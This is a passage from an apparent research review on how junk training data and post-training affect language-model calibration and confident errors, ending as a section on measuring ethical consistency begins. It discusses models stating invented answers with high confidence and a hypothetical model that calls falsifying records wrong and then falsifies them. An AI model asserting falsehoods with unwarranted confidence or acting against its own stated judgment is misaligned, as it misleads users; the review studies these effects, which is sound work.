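To count confident errors, one also has to assume how the answers spread over confidence levels. Each cell in this table gives the number of right answers out of all answers at that level:

| Confidence | Before | After, mean still 80% | After, mean down to 60% |
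|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 465 of 500 | 340 of 500 | 138 of 150 |
| 75% | 180 of 250 | 130 of 250 | 180 of 250 |
| 55% | 125 of 250 | 100 of 250 | 156 of 300 |
| 35% | none | none | 96 of 300 |
| All | 770 of 1,000 | 570 of 1,000 | 570 of 1,000 |

With 90% as the threshold for a confident error, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Before | After, mean still 80% | After, mean down to 60% |
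|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 230 | 430 | 430 |
| Confident errors | 35 | 160 | 12 |
| Share of 95%-confidence answers that are wrong | 7% | 32% | 8% |
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.1465 | 0.2865 | 0.2025 |
| – calibration error | 0.0011 | 0.0553 | 0.0009 |
| – resolution | 0.0317 | 0.0139 | 0.0435 |
| – uncertainty | 0.1771 | 0.2451 | 0.2451 |
| Log loss | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
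| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Both versions of the changed model make 200 more mistakes than the original. In the version whose mean confidence stays at 80%, the number of confident errors more than quadruples. In the version whose mean confidence falls to 60%, it drops from 35 to 12, and ECE stays at 0.03. A model can therefore give more wrong answers without becoming worse calibrated or increasing its number of confident errors.

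The number of confident mistakes dropped to 12 because the model gave far fewer confident answers. Those it still gives are wrong 8% of the time, about as often as before. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures overconfidence by this share, the fraction of answers above a confidence threshold that are wrong. The share helps a user decide whether to trust a confident answer, while the count is more useful for estimating how many confident mistakes they will meet.

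The Brier score and log loss get worse even when confidence falls in step with accuracy. When the Brier score is split into its components, calibration error barely changes, and the increase comes entirely from the uncertainty term, which rises because accuracy is lower. Resolution rises from 0.0317 to 0.0435, mainly because a model that is right 57% of the time has more uncertainty to resolve. As a share of the uncertainty, resolution is 18% in both cases. A study that reported only a worse Brier score after junk training would show little beyond the loss of accuracy that Xing and colleagues already found.

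### Four ways to obtain a confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probabilities it assigns to tokens as it answers. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to 1 and use the highest as the confidence. For a free answer of several tokens, they usually average the token probabilities, often with a geometric mean so that long answers don't get low scores just because they are long. Both methods require access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not offer.

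In free answers, token probabilities depend on wording as well as belief. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller et al., 2025) distinguishes confidence in a particular string of words from confidence in its meaning. "Berlin's the capital of Germany" and "The capital of Germany is Berlin!" are equally true, but a model can give them very different probabilities. In an early example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki et al., 2020), the question was how to describe someone who had practised for months for a driving test. Replacing the correct answer "devoted" with "dedicated" raised the answer's probability from 0.04 to 0.94. This is a particular danger after training on tweets, because a model that has picked up a new style may give lower probabilities to formal answers that it still believes as much as before.

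Another way is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, either along with the answer or in a separate request about whether the answer is right. This works with any chatbot, but the numbers are coarse. The model in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment used eight different values for 10,705 answers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) gets finer values from the probability the model assigns to each possible digit of the percentage, though this again requires access to those probabilities.

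Researchers can also look at verbal markers such as "certainly", "probably" and "I think", which are what most users see. These are hard to turn into numbers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked ten people in each of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence that an AI's phrasing conveyed. The average range for English was 23 points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into cautious phrases than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into firm ones. Terranova, Birch and Ross therefore represent each phrase by a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. A study of junk data could do the same, but should also check whether the tweets changed the model's vocabulary, since a model that says "definitely" more often may only have learned how people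 write on Twitter.

Researchers can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, the measured confidence is 0.7. This method handles differences in wording well if researchers group answers by meaning, but it multiplies the computation needed. It also fails when a model has firmly learned something false. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and checked each answer against three further samples. All three samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight.

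### How the methods disagree

The four methods often give such different results that they seem unlikely to be interchangeable measures of a single inner degree of certainty in each model.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared models' stated percentages with their token probabilities for the same answers to a hard exam with ten options per question. The models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was overconfident on both measures, with an ECE of 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.78 for stated percentages.

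Terranova and colleagues compared all four methods on 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across samples, verbal markers and stated percentages. On free answers, verbal markers did better than token probabilities, but both were poorly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.49 and 0.54. Instruction tuning worsened the calibration of token probabilities and sample agreement but improved that of percentages and verbal markers. In the tweet experiment, every model was instruction-tuned after training on the tweets, so if junk data changed how a model responded to that tuning, one method could show more overconfidence and another less.

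Even a single method can give conflicting results. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer, its grade and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they read its token probability. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The models looked mostly underconfident with the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 combinations with the original prompt. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the order of the confidences changed as well as their level. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change of prompt also changed whether token probabilities or stated percentages had the lower ECE. Switching to another way of estimating calibration error moved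 the difference between these two methods by at most 0.027, compared with 0.287 for the change of prompt.

Stated confidence is also sensitive to wording. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask about the same answers, the confidence for between 4% and 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. Kim and Kang had models rate ready-made answers and found that correct ones received only 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong ones. In 22% of pairs, the wrong answer received more. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' stated confidence changes less when the request is reworded, which is a reason to be especially careful with models as small as those in the tweet experiment.

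Question format may affect measured calibration more than any other factor. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested GPT-4o on more than 4,000 short factual questions. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.450 when it had to produce the answers itself and 0.037 when it could choose from four options. Accuracy also rose from 35% to 73%, so part of the improvement may reflect easier questions, but a single ECE still can't describe GPT-4o's calibration across both formats.

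### A sound before-and-after test

Because prompts and formats alone can shift confidence this much, a test of junk data has to keep everything else the same. It needs at least three models: the original, one trained on junk, and one trained on control data. All three should go through the same instruction tuning. The main result is the difference between the junk and control models. The web text and random tweets that Xing and colleagues added later would make good additional controls.

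All the models should answer the same questions, with the same prompt and in the same format. Kim and Kang recommend publishing the full prompt, including the hidden formatting that marks the user's turn, and stating exactly where in the text the researchers read the probability. The test should use at least two methods, such as option probabilities and stated percentages. If the stated percentages rise after training on junk data but the option probabilities do not, the model may have learned only to sound more confident.

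Junk training makes models skip step-by-step reasoning, which makes their confidence harder to measure. Once a model has written "so the answer is C", the probability that it will choose C is close to 1, however poor the argument. A model that answers at once has written no such conclusion, so its option probabilities may be less extreme. Comparing these probabilities would confuse the amount of reasoning with confidence. It is better to sample several complete answers, reasoning included, and measure how often they agree. Researchers can also test direct answers separately by saving the option probabilities that the ARC software already calculates.

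Researchers should repeat training with several random seeds, the starting numbers that determine, for example, the order of the examples, so that they can distinguish effects of the data from chance variation between runs. Alves and Vermeersch trained their small classifier 100 times with different seeds, and its AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.88. That classifier has only 2,305 parameters, however, and a language model with eight billion may not be as stable.

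Results also need uncertainty intervals. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws test questions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result a thousand times or more to show how much it varies. Each draw should use the same questions for the junk and control models, so that a batch of hard questions affects both. For models like those in the example, the 1,172 questions in ARC-Challenge would be enough to estimate the gap between mean confidence and accuracy to within 2 or 3 points. Resampling questions doesn't capture differences between training runs, so the draws should include the seeds too. The number of errors matters as much as the number of questions. Meyer and colleagues had only eight or nine errors per model, so they rightly treat their intervals as descriptive.

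Grading errors can make a model look overconfident, because a correct answer given with confidence counts as a confident error if the grader rejects it. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand. After they corrected four grades and removed one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. In a study of junk data, a grader might also reject correct answers from the model trained on junk because they are clipped or slangy. Whoever checks the grades should not know which model wrote each answer.

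### Matched accuracy and missing answers

A junk model will usually be less accurate than its control, and ECE depends on accuracy. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the high token confidences from the original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none with accuracy below 50%. The test should therefore report both a plain comparison and one at matched accuracy. The first shows whether the junk model is more overconfident in practice, and the second whether it is more overconfident than a control model that makes as many mistakes.

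One way to match accuracy is to damage the control model on purpose. Training Llama on control tweets at ten times the usual learning rate gave it a lower direct ARC-Challenge score than the ordinary junk model, so some rate in between should give the same score. But the higher rate may itself affect confidence. Another way is to give the control model harder questions until its accuracy matches. The difficulty ratings must then come from other models, because choosing questions that the control model got wrong would make it look overconfident even if it was well calibrated.

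Matching can't fix a comparison in which accuracy has collapsed. *Beyond the Final Layer* found that Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 0.42, but one of its better Brier scores, 0.20, and advises against interpreting calibration when accuracy is at or below chance. A model that has 42% confidence in every answer and gets them all wrong shows the same contradiction, with an ECE of 0.42 and a Brier score of only 0.18. The junk model that Xing and colleagues trained at the highest learning rate did no better than guessing, so it would be a poor subject for a calibration test.

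Refusals, abstentions and unusable replies should be counted separately. In Chhikara's test with free answers, GPT-4o left 8% of the questions unanswered and Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model, left 33%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) calculates ECE only over the questions that a model answers, which is reasonable if readers are also told how many it declined. *ConfidenceBench* instead treats a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that decline the hardest questions look better. In the 1,000-question example, a model that declined 130 of the questions it would have got wrong would raise its accuracy on the rest from 57% to 66% without getting any more questions right. Junk training could raise or lower the number of refusals, and a model that has become worse at following instructions may also fail to state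 a confidence. Reporting calibration with and without these cases would show how much of any change in calibration depends on them.

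## How poor data can produce confident errors

The usual training loss rewards accurate probabilities as well as right answers, so whether poor data leads to confident errors depends on how the data is wrong and how many times the model trains on it. Researchers have measured some of the ways this happens, mostly in small models. Other explanations, including those that apply best to training on junk tweets, are still conjectures.

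### Falsehoods that the corpus repeats

Suppose a corpus contains many passages that answer the same question, and 70% of them give the same false answer while 30% give the true one. Let *q* be the probability that the model assigns to the false answer, leaving 1 − *q* for the true one. The average pre-training penalty over these passages, known as the cross-entropy, is

L(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

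The slope of this curve is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.7, where the penalty reaches its minimum of 0.61. The penalty rises to 0.76 if the model gives the falsehood a probability of 90%, and to 2.11 if the model gives it 5%. Training therefore penalizes a model that is 95% sure of the truth more than one that is 90% sure of the falsehood.

The best-fitting model assigns the false answer a probability of 70%, which matches how often it appears in the passages. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated to the text, but its most probable answer is false. If the software always picks the most probable answer, every user who asks the question gets the falsehood. This would not count as a confident error under a 90% threshold, but repeating a falsehood that appears in 95% of the passages would.

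The effect on a calibration score depends on the other questions in the test. If answers with 70% support in the corpus are true 70% of the time, a model whose confidence matches that support is also calibrated about the world. Calibration is worse on questions where the majority answer is wrong more often than its share of the corpus suggests, such as those about common misconceptions. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues published in 2022, showed that language models reproduce falsehoods common among people, but it did not show how confident the models were in them.

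*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model, one that has only been pre-trained, should be calibrated to its training text. The argument concerns all outputs to which the model gives more than a certain probability. If the model produces these outputs more often than the corpus contains them, scaling down their probabilities by a common factor would reduce the training loss. Training that has settled at a minimum of the loss should already have made this improvement.

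Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply similar reasoning to the meaning of whole answers. They argue that a base model should be calibrated if it can predict which answer it is likely to give before it starts writing. They drew 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning. Nearly all the base models, including models with less than a billion parameters, were well calibrated on trivia and maths when they answered without reasoning first. Such models learn largely from web text, so the usual amount of error and junk in it evidently does not prevent good calibration on ordinary questions.

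Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a calibrated model must invent some rare facts, however good its training data is. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But a calibrated model that doesn't know a birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so it should have low confidence in these wrong answers.

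The 70% result holds for an ideal model. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested how closely real models follow the proportions in their data. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct and wrong solutions equal probability.

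When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter and therefore more probable. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%, but smaller models showed no such preference. Consistent falsehoods therefore seem more dangerous than scattered mistakes, though one false rule of a different design got less than its share. Krestnikov measured these figures on problems from the training set, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so applying them to a 70% falsehood is an extrapolation.

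Another experiment suggests that added errors do little harm to models. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), researchers trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on web text with growing amounts of incorrect data added. Log loss on clean text rose only slightly. Since log loss penalizes badly calibrated probabilities, the next-word predictions cannot have become much less calibrated on that text. The result may not extend to popular myths, because they repeat the same wrong answer many times.

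The 70% is an average over all passages on the subject, so context also matters. Suppose 49 of 50 forum passages are false, as are 21 of 50 passages from reference works. The overall share is 70%, but the best-fitting model gives the falsehood a probability of 98% after text that reads like a forum and 42% after text that reads like a reference work. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that falsehoods cluster in this way. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as they would be by chance. A corpus can therefore contain many falsehoods that rarely affect the answer to a soberly worded question.

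### Unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model to make claims it has no basis for, even if every training example is true. For instance, one example might pair a question about where an obscure botanist was born with the correct town. A model with no information about the botanist might assign that town a probability of 0.01%, which gives a loss of 9.2, compared with 0.1 for an answer to which it assigns 90%. Training on the example therefore shifts the model strongly towards the new answer. The model can memorise the town, but it may also learn to name some town whenever it is asked where an unfamiliar person was born.

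Early evidence on errors comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Gekhman and colleagues, which examined models answering factual questions from memory. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), they found that models hallucinated more as the share of new knowledge in the fine-tuning data grew. Kalai and colleagues add that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. One plausible explanation is that the model first learns the required answer format and only later memorises facts it had no basis for.

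In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, its reply imitates the replies paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those examples came with firm answers, the model gives a firm answer. By the same logic, examples paired with "I don't know" should teach it to admit ignorance.

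Later work comes closer to measuring confidence. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes a 2025 finding by Sun and colleagues that after a model learns a new fact, the probability of the words in its answer rises even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned the botanist's town might become more likely to name it as the birthplace of a chemist. Sun and colleagues measured a rise in the probability of irrelevant answers, which does not show that calibration worsens across a whole test.

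Junk text may have the same effect, but this is conjecture. Gossip about minor celebrities is full of names and claims that are new to a model. A lie can be just as unfamiliar to a model that has learned the truth, since the model also gives it a low probability. If novelty causes the damage, checking facts before training would remove the lies but not the harm from true, obscure statements.

### Wrong labels and repeated examples

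Random mistakes in training labels can make a model too cautious. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a 395-million-parameter model that chooses from a list of options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. They deliberately replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with wrong ones and tested the model on 1,065 questions with unaltered labels. These are the results, with the last column in percentage points:

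| Wrong labels added | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 0.070 | +6.6 |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 0.064 | −4.6 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 0.131 | −12.3 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 0.244 | −24.3 |
| 20%, always the most confusable option | 79.4% | 0.089 | −7.2 |

The cross-entropy argument predicts this direction. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, the best-fitting model gives the original label a probability of 80%. The original label is still the most probable one, so the model can be right far more than 80% of the time while being only 80% sure. Random label noise resembles label smoothing, in which developers set the target for the right answer below 100% to prevent overconfidence. In the experiment, however, the training software also adjusted the model's confidence using a sample of the corrupted labels, and that adjustment could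 account for part of the shift.

With 10% random errors, ECE was slightly lower than without any, although the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident.

Consistent labelling errors reduced accuracy more than random ones. When Khan and Misri replaced each affected label with the option the model was most likely to confuse with it, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 points for the same number of random errors. Mean confidence was about the same, at 72% and 71%, even though the model made more mistakes after training on the consistent errors. If the confusable option replaced more than half of the labels for a given answer, the best-fitting model would assign the wrong option the highest probability, and its confidence would grow with the share of bad labels.

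Repeating the training data made the model's probabilities less reliable, whereas random noise had the opposite effect. When Khan and Misri trained on 143 correctly labelled rows for 54 passes instead of 4, ECE tripled from 0.067 to 0.206, while accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, a gain small enough to be chance. With 564 rows and 20 passes, ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.131. The model probably memorised its few examples and then gave its answers on new examples equally high probabilities. Most of these figures come from single training runs of a small classifier, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size in a chatbot.

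The loss function used in training can also affect whether wrong labels raise or lower calibration error. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) compared three loss functions as the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 20%. With ordinary cross-entropy, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.32, then fell to 0.28. With the two loss functions designed to resist noise, ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.37 with one and fell from 0.29 to 0.24 with the other. The task was recognising signs, so the numbers don't carry over to text, but they are a reason not to assume that bad labels always cause overconfidence.

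Narrow or lopsided data can cause confident errors because models can learn shortcuts from it. If nearly every training sentence containing "not" has the same label, a model can learn to rely on that word and ignore the rest of the sentence. In *Learning Shortcuts*, a survey of earlier research, Bihani and Rayz (2024) report that models make overconfident predictions when such a cue is present, whether or not the predictions are right. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) hypothesizes that tuning on a small or heavily selected dataset can raise confidence faster than accuracy. A dataset of sensational posts could contain similar shortcuts, but this is speculation.

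### Unchecked text written by the model itself

The most detailed test of how poor data affects calibration uses machine-generated text. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, answer 3,000 trivia questions. They fine-tuned it on its own answers, both right and wrong, then had the new model answer the same questions. After five rounds of this, they tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions from a different collection. They ran each main version of the experiment three times with different random seeds.

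The original model was right 57.3% of the time with a mean confidence of 96.3%. Its confidence could hardly rise further, which made it a poor starting point for measuring overconfidence, so Sumit and colleagues calibrated it first. The model calculates its probabilities from scores, which they divided by a fixed number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and this model needed one of about 10.5. They applied the same temperature after the five rounds, so that any new gap between confidence and accuracy would come from the training.

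Accuracy fell only slightly, to 56.7%, but mean confidence was now 4.9 points too high. Among the fifth of questions on which the model's confidence was highest, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80%. That is about 24 mistakes in 120 answers instead of 16, or 50% more of the errors a user would be most likely to believe. AUROC fell only from 0.711 to 0.704, a difference within the range of chance, because it gives equal weight to every pair of a right and a wrong answer, so changes among the most confident answers have little effect on it.

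The fault was not simply that a machine had written the answers. Suppose a model trains on answers *y* drawn at random from its own probabilities *p*(*y*). The average push on its parameters is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇ ln *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.

Here ∇ is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise the total, and the updates cancel out. A model that gives one answer 60% and another 40% should, on average, keep those probabilities.

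The experiment departed from this ideal in two common ways. First, it sampled only from the most probable tokens that together reached 95% probability, so the model always chose a token that had at least 95% on its own. This happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds, which made the training text look more certain than the model had been. Second, it trained on each answer twice. If the model happened to draw the answer it had given a 40% probability, both passes pushed it towards that answer.

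To separate the causes, Sumit and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities. In the standard experiment, entropy on the model's own answers fell by 60% over four rounds. The next table compares some of the versions they ran, with the last column again in percentage points:

| Training text in each round | Entropy kept per round | Accuracy after five rounds | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
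|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, two passes | 80% | 56.7% | +4.9 |
| Half of own answers, two passes | 88% | 56.4% | −0.3 |
| Own answers, one pass | 94% | 56.9% | −1.7 |
| Half own answers, half reference answers | 131% | 56.9% | −19.0 |

Training for a single pass over the answers prevented most of the entropy loss. Only part of this benefit came from training less, because two passes over half the answers took the same number of steps but helped less. In the only run that combined a single pass with sampling from the full set of tokens, entropy stayed flat, as the equation predicts. The model's multiple-choice confidence still ended 7.3 points too low, so stable entropy does not guarantee stable calibration.

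The comparison with reference answers is the closest thing here to a controlled test of data quality. Replacing half of the unchecked answers with the correct ones supplied with the questions barely changed accuracy but left the model underconfident by 19 points. Relative to accuracy, the model trained only on unchecked text was about 24 points more confident. However, the better data disturbed the model's original calibration much more than the unchecked text did, but towards underconfidence. The reference answers also differed from the model's own in wording and familiarity, so correctness may not fully explain the difference.

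The result also seems to conflict with the idea that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to assert things. A model this small can't have known many of the reference answers, yet training on them lowered its confidence. The test format may explain this, since a model could learn to name things firmly in free answers without becoming more confident when choosing between four letters.

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, report a larger effect, but their figures are inconsistent. They mixed unfiltered machine-written examples into the fine-tuning data of Pythia, a family of open research models. With 30% synthetic data, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error on school maths problems rose from 0.08 to 0.14 after one round and to 0.28 after three. Its accuracy fell from 24.1% to 23.8% after one round and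 to 18.9% after three. Du and colleagues conclude that calibration worsens before accuracy does and can serve as an early warning.

However, the same paper elsewhere gives the accuracy after that first round as 19.3%. If that figure is correct, accuracy had already fallen by almost five points, so there was no early warning. The fall in accuracy would also be a simpler explanation for the change in overconfidence. Du and colleagues report a gap between mean confidence and accuracy of 5 points before training and 11 points afterwards. If confidence stayed at about 29% while accuracy fell to 19.3%, the gap would be almost 10 points. Their formula for a safe share of synthetic data also conflicts with the text, giving about 16% for the largest model instead of 27%. The early-warning claim needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

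The two experiments support the claim that repeated training on unchecked machine-written answers can make a model overconfident, and that the training procedure matters as much as the text. This claim is narrower than one about poor data in general, because neither experiment used tweets, abuse or falsehoods written by people.

### A tone of certainty

Text written in a confident tone might teach a model to sound sure without changing the probabilities of its answers. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Less Data Approximates More* that this happens in fields such as finance and cybersecurity, where documents tend to be definitive. They write that tuning on these documents "may thus encourage assertive answers" that go beyond what the model knows. They offer this as a reason for their training method but did not test it separately.

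The cross-entropy argument makes the idea plausible. If 2% of the answers in a corpus contain a phrase like "I'm not sure", the best-fitting model hedges in 2% of its answers. People who don't know the answer to a question online usually say nothing, so written answers express less doubt than readers of the question felt. Short viral posts have little room for qualifications, so they may express even less doubt. Checking this would require counting the hedges in junk and control tweets.

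Researchers have measured one part of this explanation, that training can change a model's stated confidence with little effect on the quality of its answers. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training Llama 3 8B to state its confidence better reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049, while the quality of its answers stayed the same or improved slightly. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to shift stated confidence by altering a model's internal activity as it writes. The method matches the stated confidence to a separate internal signal of whether the answer is right, which is useful only because the two can differ.

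Training examples that overstate confidence can also make a model overconfident. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to state its confidence in each answer. When the target percentages were based directly on how often the model's own answers agreed, they were too high, and so were the percentages the trained model stated. Correcting the targets for actual accuracy reduced this overconfidence.

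These experiments used examples with explicit confidence levels, which tweets lack. A confident tone in training data seems more likely to affect a model's use of words such as "definitely" than the percentages it gives. Human annotators could have a similar influence, since Hager and colleagues suggest that models overstate their confidence partly because annotators prefer text that expresses less uncertainty. One could test the effect of tone by training two copies of a model on the same statements, worded firmly for one copy and cautiously for the other.

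### Answers without reasoning

Thought-skipping, which became more common after training on junk tweets, might leave out intermediate steps that would have lowered a model's confidence. A person who works through a sum on paper may find that two steps contradict each other and become less sure of the result, a warning they would miss if they answered immediately. That language models behave similarly is a conjecture, and the closest evidence suggests it doesn't hold in general.

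Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on maths problems when they answered at once, but poorly calibrated and underconfident when they reasoned step by step. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 60%. When this happens on most problems, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. Their theory predicts poor calibration with step-by-step reasoning because a model can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

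With step-by-step reasoning, chat models were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on a set consisting mainly of competition problems. Losing that reasoning could therefore make a model more or less overconfident, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. Nakkiran and colleagues controlled the reasoning through the prompt, so a model that skips reasoning because of its training data, despite an instruction to think, may behave differently.

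### Post-training without poor data

Post-training, the instruction tuning and reward training that turn a base model into a chatbot, can increase overconfidence more than any of the poor data described above. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The base models each gave 38 to 104 high-confidence wrong answers, or at most 0.5%. After post-training, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo 12B. The post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability of at least 95%, especially on obscure subjects, where the base models had given low probabilities.

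Reward training has this effect because it uses a different formula. Take a group of questions on which a model's favourite answer is right 60% of the time and its second choice is right the other 40%. Let *q* be the probability with which it gives the favourite. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing, the average reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*.

Expected reward is highest when *q*, the probability that the model gives its top answer, is 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at *q* = 0.6. Training for reward alone would therefore lead the model to give that answer every time, with complete confidence, although it is right only 60% of the time. Developers usually limit how far a model may move from its earlier version, which keeps it from becoming completely confident. Kalai and colleagues point out that the same scoring discourages admissions of ignorance,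 because "I don't know" scores nothing and a guess might score a point. These effects can occur even when no training example is false or badly written.

The kind of post-training affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one tuned on example answers, and one also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. The version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Under their theory, tuning on example answers can preserve calibration because it uses cross-entropy.

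Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), however, found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that a range of open models became significantly less well calibrated after instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models across several ways of asking for their confidence, with or without the usual chat formatting. These findings don't necessarily contradict the Mistral result, because models labelled "instruction-tuned" have often also gone through preference or reward training, and cross-entropy only favours calibration on questions like those in the training data.

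Post-training can also correct errors that a model learned from poor text. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A chatbot may therefore repeat fewer popular myths than its base model but be more confident in the errors that remain.

The effect of junk tweets on confidence is hard to predict. The models in the tweet experiment were chat models, so they were probably overconfident before they were trained on the tweets. Continual pre-training then returned to cross-entropy loss, which rewards calibrated probabilities for the next word, and this might have reduced their overconfidence whether the tweets were junk or not. Both the junk and control models could have ended up less overconfident than the original, with the junk model still more overconfident than its control.

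## How ethical consistency can be measured

Researchers can measure ethical consistency by checking whether a model gives the same moral judgment when they ask the same question in another way, and whether it acts on that judgment. Unlike calibration tests, which compare a model's confidence with an answer key, these checks work on the many moral questions that have no agreed answer, but they do not show whether the judgment is a good one.

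### Four properties that reports run together

| Property | What a test checks | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Does the model decline to help with harm? | It writes a scam email on request |
| Moral views | Does it judge acts sensibly? | It approves of blaming a colleague for one's own mistake |
| Steady judgment | Does it give equivalent cases the same verdict? | It agrees that an act is wrong, then agrees that the same act is all right |
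| Acting on judgment | Does it do what its verdict implies? | It calls falsifying records wrong, then falsifies them |

Ethical consistency covers making steady moral judgments and acting on them, but not refusal or moral views. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) summarises earlier work which found that open models form a broad representation of morality during pre-training, and that the decision to refuse, added in post-training, draws on only a narrow part of it. A model that helps with a scam after training on junk data might therefore still call the scam wrong. The tweet experiment can't show whether this happens, because Xing and colleagues only had GPT-4o rate how risky each reply was.

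Moral views are also hard to test because a model's good answer may come from reasoning about the case or from reproducing patterns in its training data, and the answer alone doesn't show which. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

### A simple score

The simplest measure of steady judgment is the share of pairs of equivalent cases that receive the same verdict:

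agreement = pairs with the same verdict / all pairs

Suppose a researcher asks two invented models about six acts, first in the form "Is it wrong to do this?" and then "Is it all right to do this?" The table gives the verdicts that their answers imply:

| Act | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Faking an injury to win a match | fine, fine | wrong, wrong |
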